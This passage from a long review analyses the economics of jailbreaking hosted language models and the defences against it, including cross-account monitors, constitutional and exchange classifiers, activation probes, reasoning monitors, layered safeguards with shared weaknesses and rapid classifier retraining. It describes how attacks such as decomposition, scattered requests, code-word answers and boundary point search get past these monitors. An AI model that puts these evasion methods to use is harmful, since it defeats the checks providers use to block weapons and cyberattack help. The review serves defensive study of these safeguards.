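On a real service, attacks are presumably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. The researchers found that the stateful monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, so the advantage could be smaller in practice than in the table. Even the lowest error rate here would mean refusals in about 15,000 of every million harmless conversations.

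The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. Six red-teamers attacked it for two months, producing over 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. They tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak across sessions, and the monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up elsewhere. This is encouraging for the defence against home-made jailbreaks, because even if software writes the variants cheaply and in private, testing them on the target exposes them to the provider.

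Some attacks leave a monitor much less evidence. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into questions that each look harmless, then combines the answers. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for such questions that uses only the text of the requests and no information about users. The detector recognised over 76% of the harmful goals while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

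*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared the attackers' questions with 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of information, and allowed a defence to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten defences it tested either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

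There is also a proof that better software can't solve this problem. If identical questions arrive from accounts the provider can't connect, it can't tell from the questions whether one person will combine the answers. Attackers who can retry will eventually learn what gets through.

The proof is less discouraging about detecting jailbreak searches. Decomposition works because many innocent people ask the same questions. Few of them send dozens of disguised versions of a request for a nerve agent. A jailbreak search also produces refusals, which the provider can count.

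### The privacy objection

Monitoring of this kind requires the provider to keep and compare the prompts of all its users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their requests. Anthropic found that the covert platform for virologists used such an arrangement to hide its content. Anthropic argues that providing advanced biology help safely requires keeping some data and checking who the user is.

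The same threat report shows why people might object to monitoring. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded it requests containing company documents, live passwords and surveillance records. The people who wrote these requests thought they were using a different company's model and had never agreed to send anything to Anthropic. The monitoring exposed serious misconduct, but it did so by revealing the victims' private data to another company.

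Identity checks would help with the problem that Sun, Zhao and colleagues identified, because the checks make it harder to appear as many unrelated people. They acknowledge that strong identity requirements reduce access and privacy. People without accepted documents are affected most, along with those who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

Providers also ban some people by mistake. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. The error rate for all bans may be different, since fewer than 4% of banned users appealed. Many of the rest probably had fake accounts and just made new ones, but some may have been innocent people who gave up.

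A provider can make monitoring less intrusive. Sabolić and colleagues also tested a monitor whose judge reads machine-written summaries of grouped requests instead of the requests themselves, and it still stopped every standard boundary point attack. Asking for identification only when there are signs of abuse affects far fewer people than checking everyone, and seems the better compromise for general use, with stricter checks for help in fields such as virology. But the provider still has to monitor everyone's traffic to find those signs.

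## Which safeguards on hosted models hold up when attempts are cheap?

A monitor that compares requests across accounts can act only once it has several attempts to compare. Most safeguards on a hosted model check one request or answer at a time, and an attacker who can generate jailbreak attempts almost for free can keep testing these safeguards with new prompts. How well they hold up depends on their type and on whether the ones a provider combines tend to fail on the same prompts.

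### Training the model itself

Refusal training adds no computation per request, because it is built into the model, but on its own it does little against automated attempts. In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by refusal training on 5,681 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, and it blocked 14% of them. The researchers had made the attempts by combining known jailbreak techniques and kept only those that worked on a model with no safety training.

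Models that reason before they answer seem harder to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues note that more reasoning generally helps because it gives the model more room to recognize a disguised harmful request. The extra tokens raise costs for attackers, but also for legitimate customers.

Developers can also train a model to rank their own instructions above the user's. Timm and colleagues recommend this so that users can't switch off the safety rules by claiming authority or giving the model a new role. The training addresses what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives by teaching the model which instructions take priority. It should make templates that rely on role-play or false authority less effective, and it adds no computation per request either.

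This training does much less against a request in an unusual form, such as a cipher, because the request needn't contradict any instruction. API customers can also write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model trusts more than a user's message, so an attacker can pose as the developer. The provider's safety rules therefore have to outrank the developer's instructions as well as the user's. Timm and colleagues don't measure how well this training works or how many harmless requests it makes a model refuse.

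### Classifiers on requests and answers

Classifiers made a much bigger difference in Anthropic's tests. With one classifier screening requests and another screening answers, the system blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. Someone drawing at random from those attempts would need about 20 or more per success instead of one or two. At an assumed 10 cents per attempt, each success would cost at least $2 instead of 12 cents.

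Anthropic calls these safeguards Constitutional Classifiers because they start from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but purifying restricted chemicals isn't. A model that doesn't refuse requests writes examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. Software then translates and rewords them and adds known jailbreaks, and the developers train a language model on the results. To cover a new danger, they change the rules and generate new examples.

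The classifier on answers updates its score with every token and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high. This helps against prompts found by a search on home hardware, because harmful instructions look much the same whether the prompt came from a template, an attacker model or a gradient search. A new way of generating prompts therefore doesn't get past the classifier unless it also changes what the answer looks like.

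Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it sounded harmless or by producing very long answers that scored points.

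That version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it would have been useless as a product. The later version, which blocked 95% of the automated attempts, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But the paid attackers spent their thousands of hours of red-teaming on the earlier version and never tested the later one.

### Reading the answer together with the request

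*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Some attackers scattered a request through harmless text, and the request classifier missed it. Others had the model answer in code words, which seemed harmless when a classifier checked only the answer.

Disguises like these can make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on the GPQA science questions, but two such attacks reduced its score to 49% and 32%. A provider shouldn't rely on this loss, because Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

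Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request. It took 50% more computation than the two separate classifiers, mainly because a larger model now had to read every answer.

To bring the cost down, the company added a smaller classifier that checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the larger one. The average cost of such a two-stage cascade is

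cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and e is the share of traffic that reaches the second. The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average came to 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of using the larger classifier on everything. The first stage can afford many false alarms because it only sends an exchange for a closer look and doesn't refuse it.

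OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first classifier checks the topic, for instance whether a conversation is about biology. An attacker therefore has to hide the subject as well as the harmful intent. The drawback is that every innocent biology question also goes to the second classifier, which takes more compute.

The AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that the small classifier guarding it can't.

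### Probes on the model's internal activity

An activation probe takes less compute than even a small classifier. As a model processes each token, it produces thousands of numbers, called activations, at every layer. The probe turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

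A single spike in the activations could block a harmless answer, so the developers train the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks. That nearly matched the miss rate of a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

The probe's and classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of two classifiers, so one could more often catch what the other missed. Anthropic's newest system runs a probe on all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier, and then combines the two scores. With c₁ close to zero, the system uses on average about 0.055 times the compute of the classifier alone, or an eighth of the compute of the earlier cascade.

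The next table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that got a system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Computation | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
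| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The newest system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, if the separate classifiers cost about as much as the 2025 version, which added 23.7%. The newest system refuses about 500 of every million requests, and some of those must be harmful. Sharma and colleagues found, though, that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions.

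Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, got a very different result with a probe on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. On ordinary prompts, the probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 93% of the time. But it blocked none of the prompts from an automated attack, because the attack could check the probe's score and keep it in the normal range.

A home attacker can't do that to a hosted model, since the provider reveals neither the activations nor the score. The attacker learns at most whether something blocked the request. A surrogate model wouldn't help much either, because its activations differ from the target's. A text classifier is probably easier to copy at home for practice than a probe, because copying a probe would require imitating the hosted model's internals.

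### What the red-teaming shows

The table includes too few vulnerabilities to show steady progress in robustness, even though the rate fell from one per 53,000 attempts to one per 198,000. If the newest system were only as robust as the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were only as robust as the two-stage cascade, the average would be 1.7, so finding one is hardly evidence of an improvement over the cascade. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between tests.

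The drop in computation is much clearer. The newest system uses about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier and shows no sign of being weaker.

At 10 cents per attempt, one vulnerability per 198,000 attempts costs roughly $19,800 in fees. Labour was the larger expense, since the attackers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours, which would be worth about $87,000 at an assumed $50 an hour.

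Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Monitoring the reasoning

Providers of reasoning models usually hide some or all of the reasoning from the user. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the reasoning, because it can reveal that a model is complying with a harmful request even when the answer is in code. The model has to follow the user's instructions about the style of the answer, but the provider doesn't have to train it to follow them in its reasoning. An attacker who asks for code words may therefore disguise only the part the user sees.

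This should make coded answers less useful to an attacker. It probably helps less when the request is misleading. If a prompt presents dangerous chemistry as an ordinary industrial problem, the reasoning may look ordinary too.

Reading a model's reasoning takes computation. If a model reasons for 20,000 tokens and then writes a 500-token answer, a monitor that reads both must process 41 times as many tokens as one that reads only the answer. A cascade or a probe could reduce the computation needed. Timm and colleagues give no figures for how many attacks reasoning monitors catch or how often they block harmless requests, so the case for these monitors rests more on argument than on measurement.

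### What several layers can achieve

Engineers often picture layered safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

Suppose a provider has three layers and each misses 5% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

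or one in 8,000. That sounds safe, but an attacker who makes 100,000 attempts can expect 12 or 13 to get through. The chance that none does is about 1 in 270,000. At 10 cents each, all 100,000 attempts would cost $10,000, and the first success would come after $800 on average.

To keep the chance of any success in 100,000 attempts below 1%, the provider would need a pass rate of about one in 10 million. That takes six independent layers of this quality. If each layer independently blocked 1% of harmless requests, the six together would block almost 6%.

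This arithmetic overstates the attacker's success, because an attempt that gets past the safeguards may still produce a vague or wrong answer. The roughly 99,987 failed attempts also give the provider grounds to ban the account.

### When layers share a weakness

The figure of one in 8,000 depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose instead that a share *w* of attempts gets past all three layers through the same weakness, such as a language that none of them handles well. For each layer still to miss 5% overall, its miss rate on the remaining attempts must be

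m = (0.05 − w) / (1 − w),

and the share that gets past all three is w + (1 − w)m³. The table shows how quickly a small common weakness takes over.

| Attempts that exploit the common weakness | Overall pass rate | Expected successes in 100,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,000 | 12.5 | 5,545 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 895 | 112 | 620 |
| 1% | 1 in 99 | 1,007 | 69 |
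| 5% | 1 in 20 | 5,000 | 14 |

If the layers share a weakness to 1% of attempts, an attacker who spends about $7 has an even chance of success. In the last row, the layers miss exactly the same attempts, so the second and third add nothing. Each layer would look equally good in all four rows if it were tested alone.

Real layers do share weaknesses. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. Two language models that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A language model combined with fixed text-matching rules missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

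For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. Yang's two models correspond to a ρ of about 0.43. With that correlation, two layers that each miss 5% would together miss 2.3%, or one attack in 44, instead of one in 400.

The evidence doesn't yet show that combining very different kinds of safeguard is enough. Nobody was trying to defeat Yang's rules, and they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set from subjects they didn't target. Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a classifier also combines different kinds of safeguard and has faced real attackers, but the lower correlation that Cunningham and colleagues report comes from a fixed set of old attacks.

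Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B using attacks that adapted to the defence. Five had no clear effect on an automated search that evolved its prompts over 30 generations, but a guard classifier cut the search's success rate from 74% to 3%. When the researchers switched to an attacker model that rewrote its own prompts, 19% of its attacks got past the guard with a thirtieth of the search budget. The full set of safeguards running together refused 83% of harmless test requests, more than the 60% expected from their separate results.

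Some of the shared failures came from the requests and not from the safeguards, because some requests are easier to jailbreak. No two safeguards failed together clearly more often than two runs of the same attack succeeded together on the unprotected model. Vicuna is an old model with weak refusals, so these rates are weak evidence about the hosted models of 2026. They are still a good reason to attack the whole system before trusting a failure rate calculated by multiplying the safeguards' individual rates.

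Multiplying the success rates for each step can also make attackers look weaker than they are. Sharma and colleagues imagine a weapons project with many steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If ten steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the steps aren't independent, since a universal jailbreak that works on one will probably work on the next.

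### Attackers who adapt

Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks tailored to each of 12 published defences had success rates above 90%. But production systems with several layers of defence have proved much harder to break, even for attackers who could adapt. Anthropic told its first group of paid attackers how the system worked, and they still found no universal jailbreak.

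Models that are harder to jailbreak can still be jailbroken. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Timm and colleagues found no jailbreaks on the same model with their fixed prompts. The updates may explain some of the difference, but an expert who can react to each refusal is also a much harder test than a list of prepared prompts.

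Software can also react to refusals. Boundary point search, which AISI announced in February 2026, got past Anthropic's classifiers for very little money. The classifiers help against this attack mainly by forcing the attacker to send a huge number of queries, which the provider can notice.

OpenAI says it spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted everything that Timm and colleagues tried, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got it to help with cyberattacks.

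Timm and colleagues think the most robust systems result from more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of defence to ChatGPT Agent that July. The researchers tested each system from the outside, so they couldn't tell which layer stopped an attack, and better refusal training may explain some of the robustness. But their explanation fits Anthropic's own results, where classifiers blocked far more attacks than refusal training did.

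The year of attacks on Anthropic's first classifiers matters as much as the layers in the design, because Anthropic learned about scattered requests and coded answers only through those attacks. A company that copied the published design today would start with some of those lessons but would still have to find the weaknesses of its own version.

### Uneven protection

A safeguard may protect well against some kinds of harm and hardly at all against others. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, attacks seeking harassment content took about five times as much computation as those seeking cybercrime content. The model's extra safety training backfired for cybercrime and other illegal activities, where attackers got more success per unit of computation than on the original model. The researchers suspect that uneven training data is the cause, because earlier work had found over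 three times as many examples for some kinds of harm as for others.

Classifiers can widen the differences in protection between subjects, because they cover only the subjects in their rules. Anthropic's published tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Refusal training may be the only safeguard against a request for help with fraud, which would help explain why the AI Security Institute's experts jailbroke one model much faster outside biology.

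Some subjects warrant stronger safeguards because a biological weapon, for example, could kill far more people than a phishing email. The institute adds that harmful requests with few innocent uses may be easier to block without hindering legitimate work. This is harder in cybersecurity, where people who defend a network often need the same information as those who attack it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cyber and biological abilities for defenders it trusts.

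Other gaps are harder to justify. The biology jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but Timm and colleagues found about as many jailbreaks as before, or more, in each of the other four subjects they tested.

Protection varies within a subject too. When people attacked Anthropic's early classifiers, only four reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the hardest of the ten weapons questions, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. The AI Security Institute has seen models answer some malicious requests without a jailbreak. When attempts are cheap, an attacker can find these gaps by trying many questions.

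## Do defenders gain as much as attackers from cheap generation?

A company that runs a model can search for its weak spots with the same software that attackers use. It can test a system before release, write training examples for its classifiers, and check that old jailbreaks still fail. Cheap generation helps with all of this, but it does little to reduce the false alarms from screening every user's requests.

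### Attacking one's own model

A developer that attacks its own model has several advantages over an outsider. It can run gradient search on the model's real weights instead of a surrogate's, and it can make attempts without paying retail prices or risking an account ban. It can also read the model's hidden reasoning, which may show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a search on the agent in the Atlas browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, using reinforcement learning to reward successful attacks. The attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times before settling on a final version. In December 2025, OpenAI retrained the agent in response to a new class of attacks found this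 way and gave the new version to all Atlas users.

The attacks were prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The method should work for jailbreaks too. OpenAI doesn't give the attacks' success rates before or after the update, so we can't tell how much the update helped.

### What thorough testing costs

A small test costs very little. Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, in *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, ran three automated tools on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 18 harmful requests. Each tool took between three and six and a half hours on one graphics card. Two of them also used a hosted model to write prompts, which cost $0.47 for one tool and $2.70 for the other.

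The three tools obtained harmful answers to 15, 4 and 1 of the 18 requests. A firm that ran only the least successful tool would have thought the model was nearly safe.

Broad testing costs much more. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tried 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models, using 11,279 harmful requests, which produced about 12 million answers to judge. They roughly estimate that repeating the work would take 107,000 GPU hours, or $214,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. By the same arithmetic, testing one model would take 7,700 GPU hours and cost about $15,000.

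Better batching could probably reduce these costs a lot. The estimate allows up to 26 seconds per answer, and no answer exceeds 2,048 tokens, so each GPU produces at most about 80 tokens per second. A gaming card that handles many requests at once can produce 1,500 per second with a small model.

Judging the answers is expensive too. Shukla and colleagues estimated that hosted judges would cost between $1,600 and $41,000, depending on the model. They used an open-weight judge instead. By their figures, it would need about 29,400 of the GPU hours, or $59,000 at the same assumed rent. The judge was right about 94% of the time in a validation test. At that rate, it would misjudge around 700,000 of the 12 million answers, so people would still have to check the important ones.

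Even a huge search can miss a universal jailbreak. OpenAI spent 700,000 GPU hours testing the GPT-5.6 models and still missed one. A defender has to look everywhere because an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works.

### From one jailbreak to a better classifier

Once a defender has found a jailbreak, a language model can write hundreds of variants of it to train a classifier. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six kinds of attack. They started with one successful example of each, had a language model write 1,000 variants per kind, and used them to retrain a classifier that screens requests.

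The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same kinds of attack, and by a factor of more than 15 for modified attacks, such as ones that used a different cipher. Refusals of harmless requests barely rose.

Retraining with 1,000 generated variants of each kind reduced the average success rate across the original and modified attacks to about 1.3%, compared with 12% for retraining without generated variants. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants reduced the success rate by only about 40%. A defender can therefore gain a lot from a small, cheap model that writes many examples.

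The experiment used 2024 models and known attacks, and it assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak after sending the answer. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the updates work may find ways to exploit them.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that does this in a commercial product. The Chinese security company Sangfor has used it to update a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier since April 2026. For each new threat, staff spend about two hours confirming it and preparing at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. Many of the harmless examples, such as requests for material that discourages gambling, are deliberately similar to harmful ones.

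The software checks the examples and keeps all the ones the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some easier ones. It then retrains the classifier on eight data-centre GPUs. The whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs an extra round of correction. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat.

One update raised the classifier's detection rate for harmful gambling requests from 43% to 99% and cut its false positive rate on the harmless requests in that test from 18% to 1.5%. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are also weak in such languages. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, which sells the classifier.

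Training takes about six hours on eight GPUs, which costs roughly $96 at $2 per GPU hour. Labour adds $100 per update at an assumed $50 an hour. Writing 4,000 examples adds at most $60, even at the price of Claude Opus 4.5, if each is 500 tokens long. The total falls within the $102 to $581 that an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A frontier provider's larger classifiers would cost more to retrain.

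The main weakness of rapid updates is that they come after an attack has already got past the classifier. The 16 hours include the time to confirm the threat but not the time to notice it. Someone who asked one question a minute could ask 960 in that time. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that updates aren't enough if a single answer can do serious damage. Updates help more when an attacker needs access for weeks.

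Some attacks are also harder for defenders to detect or learn from. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to block simple templates after two updates, but more complex attacks took longer and often remained harder to block. When Ming and colleagues tested the same system, its detector never flagged two new kinds of misinformation because the requests looked like ordinary traffic.

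Fully automatic updates would create another risk, since an attacker could flood the system with misleading examples. Partly for this reason, Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each threat.

### Keeping old jailbreaks as tests

A defender can store each jailbreak and try it again after every change to the system. *Jailbreaker* (Gupta, 2026) describes a tool from the security company SpecterOps that keeps the prompt, the model's settings and the answer together, so that a tester can run the same set before and after a fix. The tool also sends the plain request without a jailbreak, to check whether the model would have answered it anyway.

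One refusal doesn't prove that a fix worked, because models can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak succeeds one time in five, a tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once:

1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 96%.

Running 1,000 stored jailbreaks 14 times each, with 500-token answers, produces 7 million tokens. Generating them with a small model on a gaming card that is kept busy costs about 23 cents, plus the cost of judging the answers, so a firm can afford to repeat the test after every change.

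Stored tests also catch new fixes that break older ones. Ming and colleagues retrain on examples from all previous threats, and their software blocks the release of any version that scores more than five points worse on an old threat.

### The cost of screening everyone

Suppose a hosted model receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts, and its classifier catches 95% of the attempts. The table shows the effect of different false-positive rates. The last column assumes that a person spends 30 seconds checking each wrongly blocked request.

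| Harmless requests blocked | Wrongly blocked per day | Share of blocks that are real attempts | Hours of checking per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 8,333 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.9% | 833 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 8.7% | 83 |

At a rate of 0.1%, checking would take more than 100 full-time staff, and over 99% of what they read would be harmless. In practice, a provider would check only a sample, and most of the affected users would have to rephrase their requests or give up.

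The computation is easier to manage. If each exchange has 2,000 tokens and the classifier costs 5 cents per million, screening everything costs $10,000 a day, or a hundredth of a cent per request. A cheap probe that passes only 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier would cut this to about $550 a day. Cheaper tokens would lower the bill further, but the classifier would still block the same 100,000 requests. To reduce that number, the provider would have to spend the savings on a more accurate classifier.

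An attacker has none of these running costs, but a jailbreak loses its value when the provider fixes the weakness. If a jailbreak costs U to find and works for d days, each day of access costs U/d. The estimated cost of a jailbreak for chemical weapons requests on Gemini 3.1 Pro is $307, which is about $10 a day if it works for a month and $307 a day if it works for only one. A fix also stops the jailbreak from working for everyone else who has a copy.

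Cheap generation probably helps the defender more when a hosted model has classifiers and a team that updates them. Moving generation and judging to a home computer saved the attacker only 4% in the earlier cost example. Generated examples improve a classifier much more, as the fall from 12% to 1.3% shows. This advantage depends on the provider noticing jailbreaks, and an attacker who needs only one answer may finish before the fix arrives.

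### Does attack computation outpace training?

Defenders can also use computation for adversarial training, in which they attack a model, add the attacks to its training data, retrain it and repeat. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much more computation this makes attackers use. They mostly tested classifiers, such as spam filters, with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters.

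Five rounds of training reduced attack success on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%. But at every model size they studied, doubling the computation spent on training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed. In a simple form,

attack computation ∝ (training computation)ᵏ, with k below 1.

For illustration, if k were 0.5, the defender would have to quadruple its spending to double the attacker's cost. If both sides then kept doubling their spending, the attacker would gain an advantage.

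As models got larger, attacks needed more compute relative to training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues, though this extrapolates well beyond the models they tested. Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack, and Ehghaghi and colleagues found something similar with template attacks.

The comparison also leaves out how often each side has to do the computation. In one spam-filter experiment, defensive training used 0.001% of the computation that had gone into building the model. It reduced the success rate of an attack that used 0.0001% per message from 50% to under 10%. Ten such attacks use as much computation as the training, which protects against all later ones. An attacker who has to start a new search for each message is therefore worse off than k suggests, but one with a reusable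 jailbreak can also spread the computation over many messages.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the same data under a preregistered plan to estimate how much training it takes to bring attack success on the spam task down to 10%. The compute needed for this training grew with model size to the power 0.60, more slowly than the compute needed to build the model. It was about 0.3% of the compute used to build the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

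This favors defenders, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Canale kept the attack at a fixed strength, while Howe and colleagues let the attacker spend more as the defender did. Canale's reanalysis also used the same type of attack for training and testing. When Howe and colleagues moved the attack text from the end of the prompt to the beginning, training didn't reliably protect models of any size.

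### Small firms that build on an open-weight model

Many firms build products, such as customer-service chatbots, on open-weight models. These firms may have no security team, and the model's developer may expect them to add their own safeguards.

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) at Cisco tested how well such models resist attack on their own. They sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight models. They also ran 499 longer conversations, usually of five to ten turns, in which an attacker model adapted to the answers. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

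| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| Average | 13.1% | 64.2% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the models can't maintain their safeguards over a long conversation. Some of the difference may come from having more tries. If each of seven messages had an independent 13.1% chance of success, 63% of conversations would succeed, almost exactly the average they found. Messages in a real conversation aren't independent, so the models may well have a specific weakness too. Either way, a firm that tests only with single prompts will greatly understate the risk.

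The researchers credit Google's safety work for Gemma's low rate in conversations, but that model has only a billion parameters, so it may sometimes have failed to give a useful answer. The attacker and judge were both GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and a better attacker might have succeeded more often. All eight targets are now over a year old. Cisco sells the testing product the researchers used.

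They advise firms to limit the chatbot to its intended task, add filters that check the whole conversation, limit how fast users can send requests, keep logs where appropriate and repeat the tests regularly. A firm with one graphics card can do much of the testing itself.

But a small firm lacks two of the frontier provider's advantages. The first is private access to the model. An attacker who knows or guesses which open-weight model the firm uses can download it and practise on it at home almost for free. Attacks that work there should transfer to the firm's product much more reliably than to a hosted model with secret weights. The firm's instructions and filters may still stop them, unless the attacker can download the filters and practise against those too.

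Defenders also need enough traffic to collect examples of attacks. Sangfor's system needs 30 examples. If one request in 100,000 is a jailbreak attempt, a service with 100 million requests a day receives that many in about 43 minutes, while a firm with 10,000 requests a day would wait 300 days. A firm can use cheap generation to multiply the examples it has, but not to learn of an attack that nobody there has noticed.

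For these firms, cheap local generation probably favours the attacker. They can partly offset this advantage by using a filter from a supplier that updates it with attacks seen across many customers. Sangfor's customers benefit this way, since an attack on one can improve the classifier for all.

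## Why attack a hosted model at all if an open-weight one will comply?

Someone who wants a harmful answer can download an open-weight model whose refusals someone else has already removed and ask it directly. This requires no search for a working jailbreak, no paid attempts and no account that a provider could ban. Attacking a hosted model makes sense for them only if its answers are enough better to justify the cost of the jailbreak and the risk of detection.

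Some attackers can't use an open-weight model instead. A person who wants to embarrass a provider, or to misuse a company chatbot that can read customer records, has to attack that system. Others can't afford or operate the hardware that a large open model needs.

For everyone else, the choice depends partly on how well each model does the task. Suppose the hosted model normally completes a share *h* of the tasks, the open model completes a share *o*, and jailbreaking reduces the hosted model's share by a fraction *t*. The hosted model stays ahead only if

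*h*(1 − *t*) > *o*, or equivalently *t* < 1 − *o*/*h*.

### Whether jailbreaking makes the answers worse

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Answers to dangerous questions are hard to check, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They also rewrote school mathematics problems to be about dangerous subjects, so that ordinary models would refuse them. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

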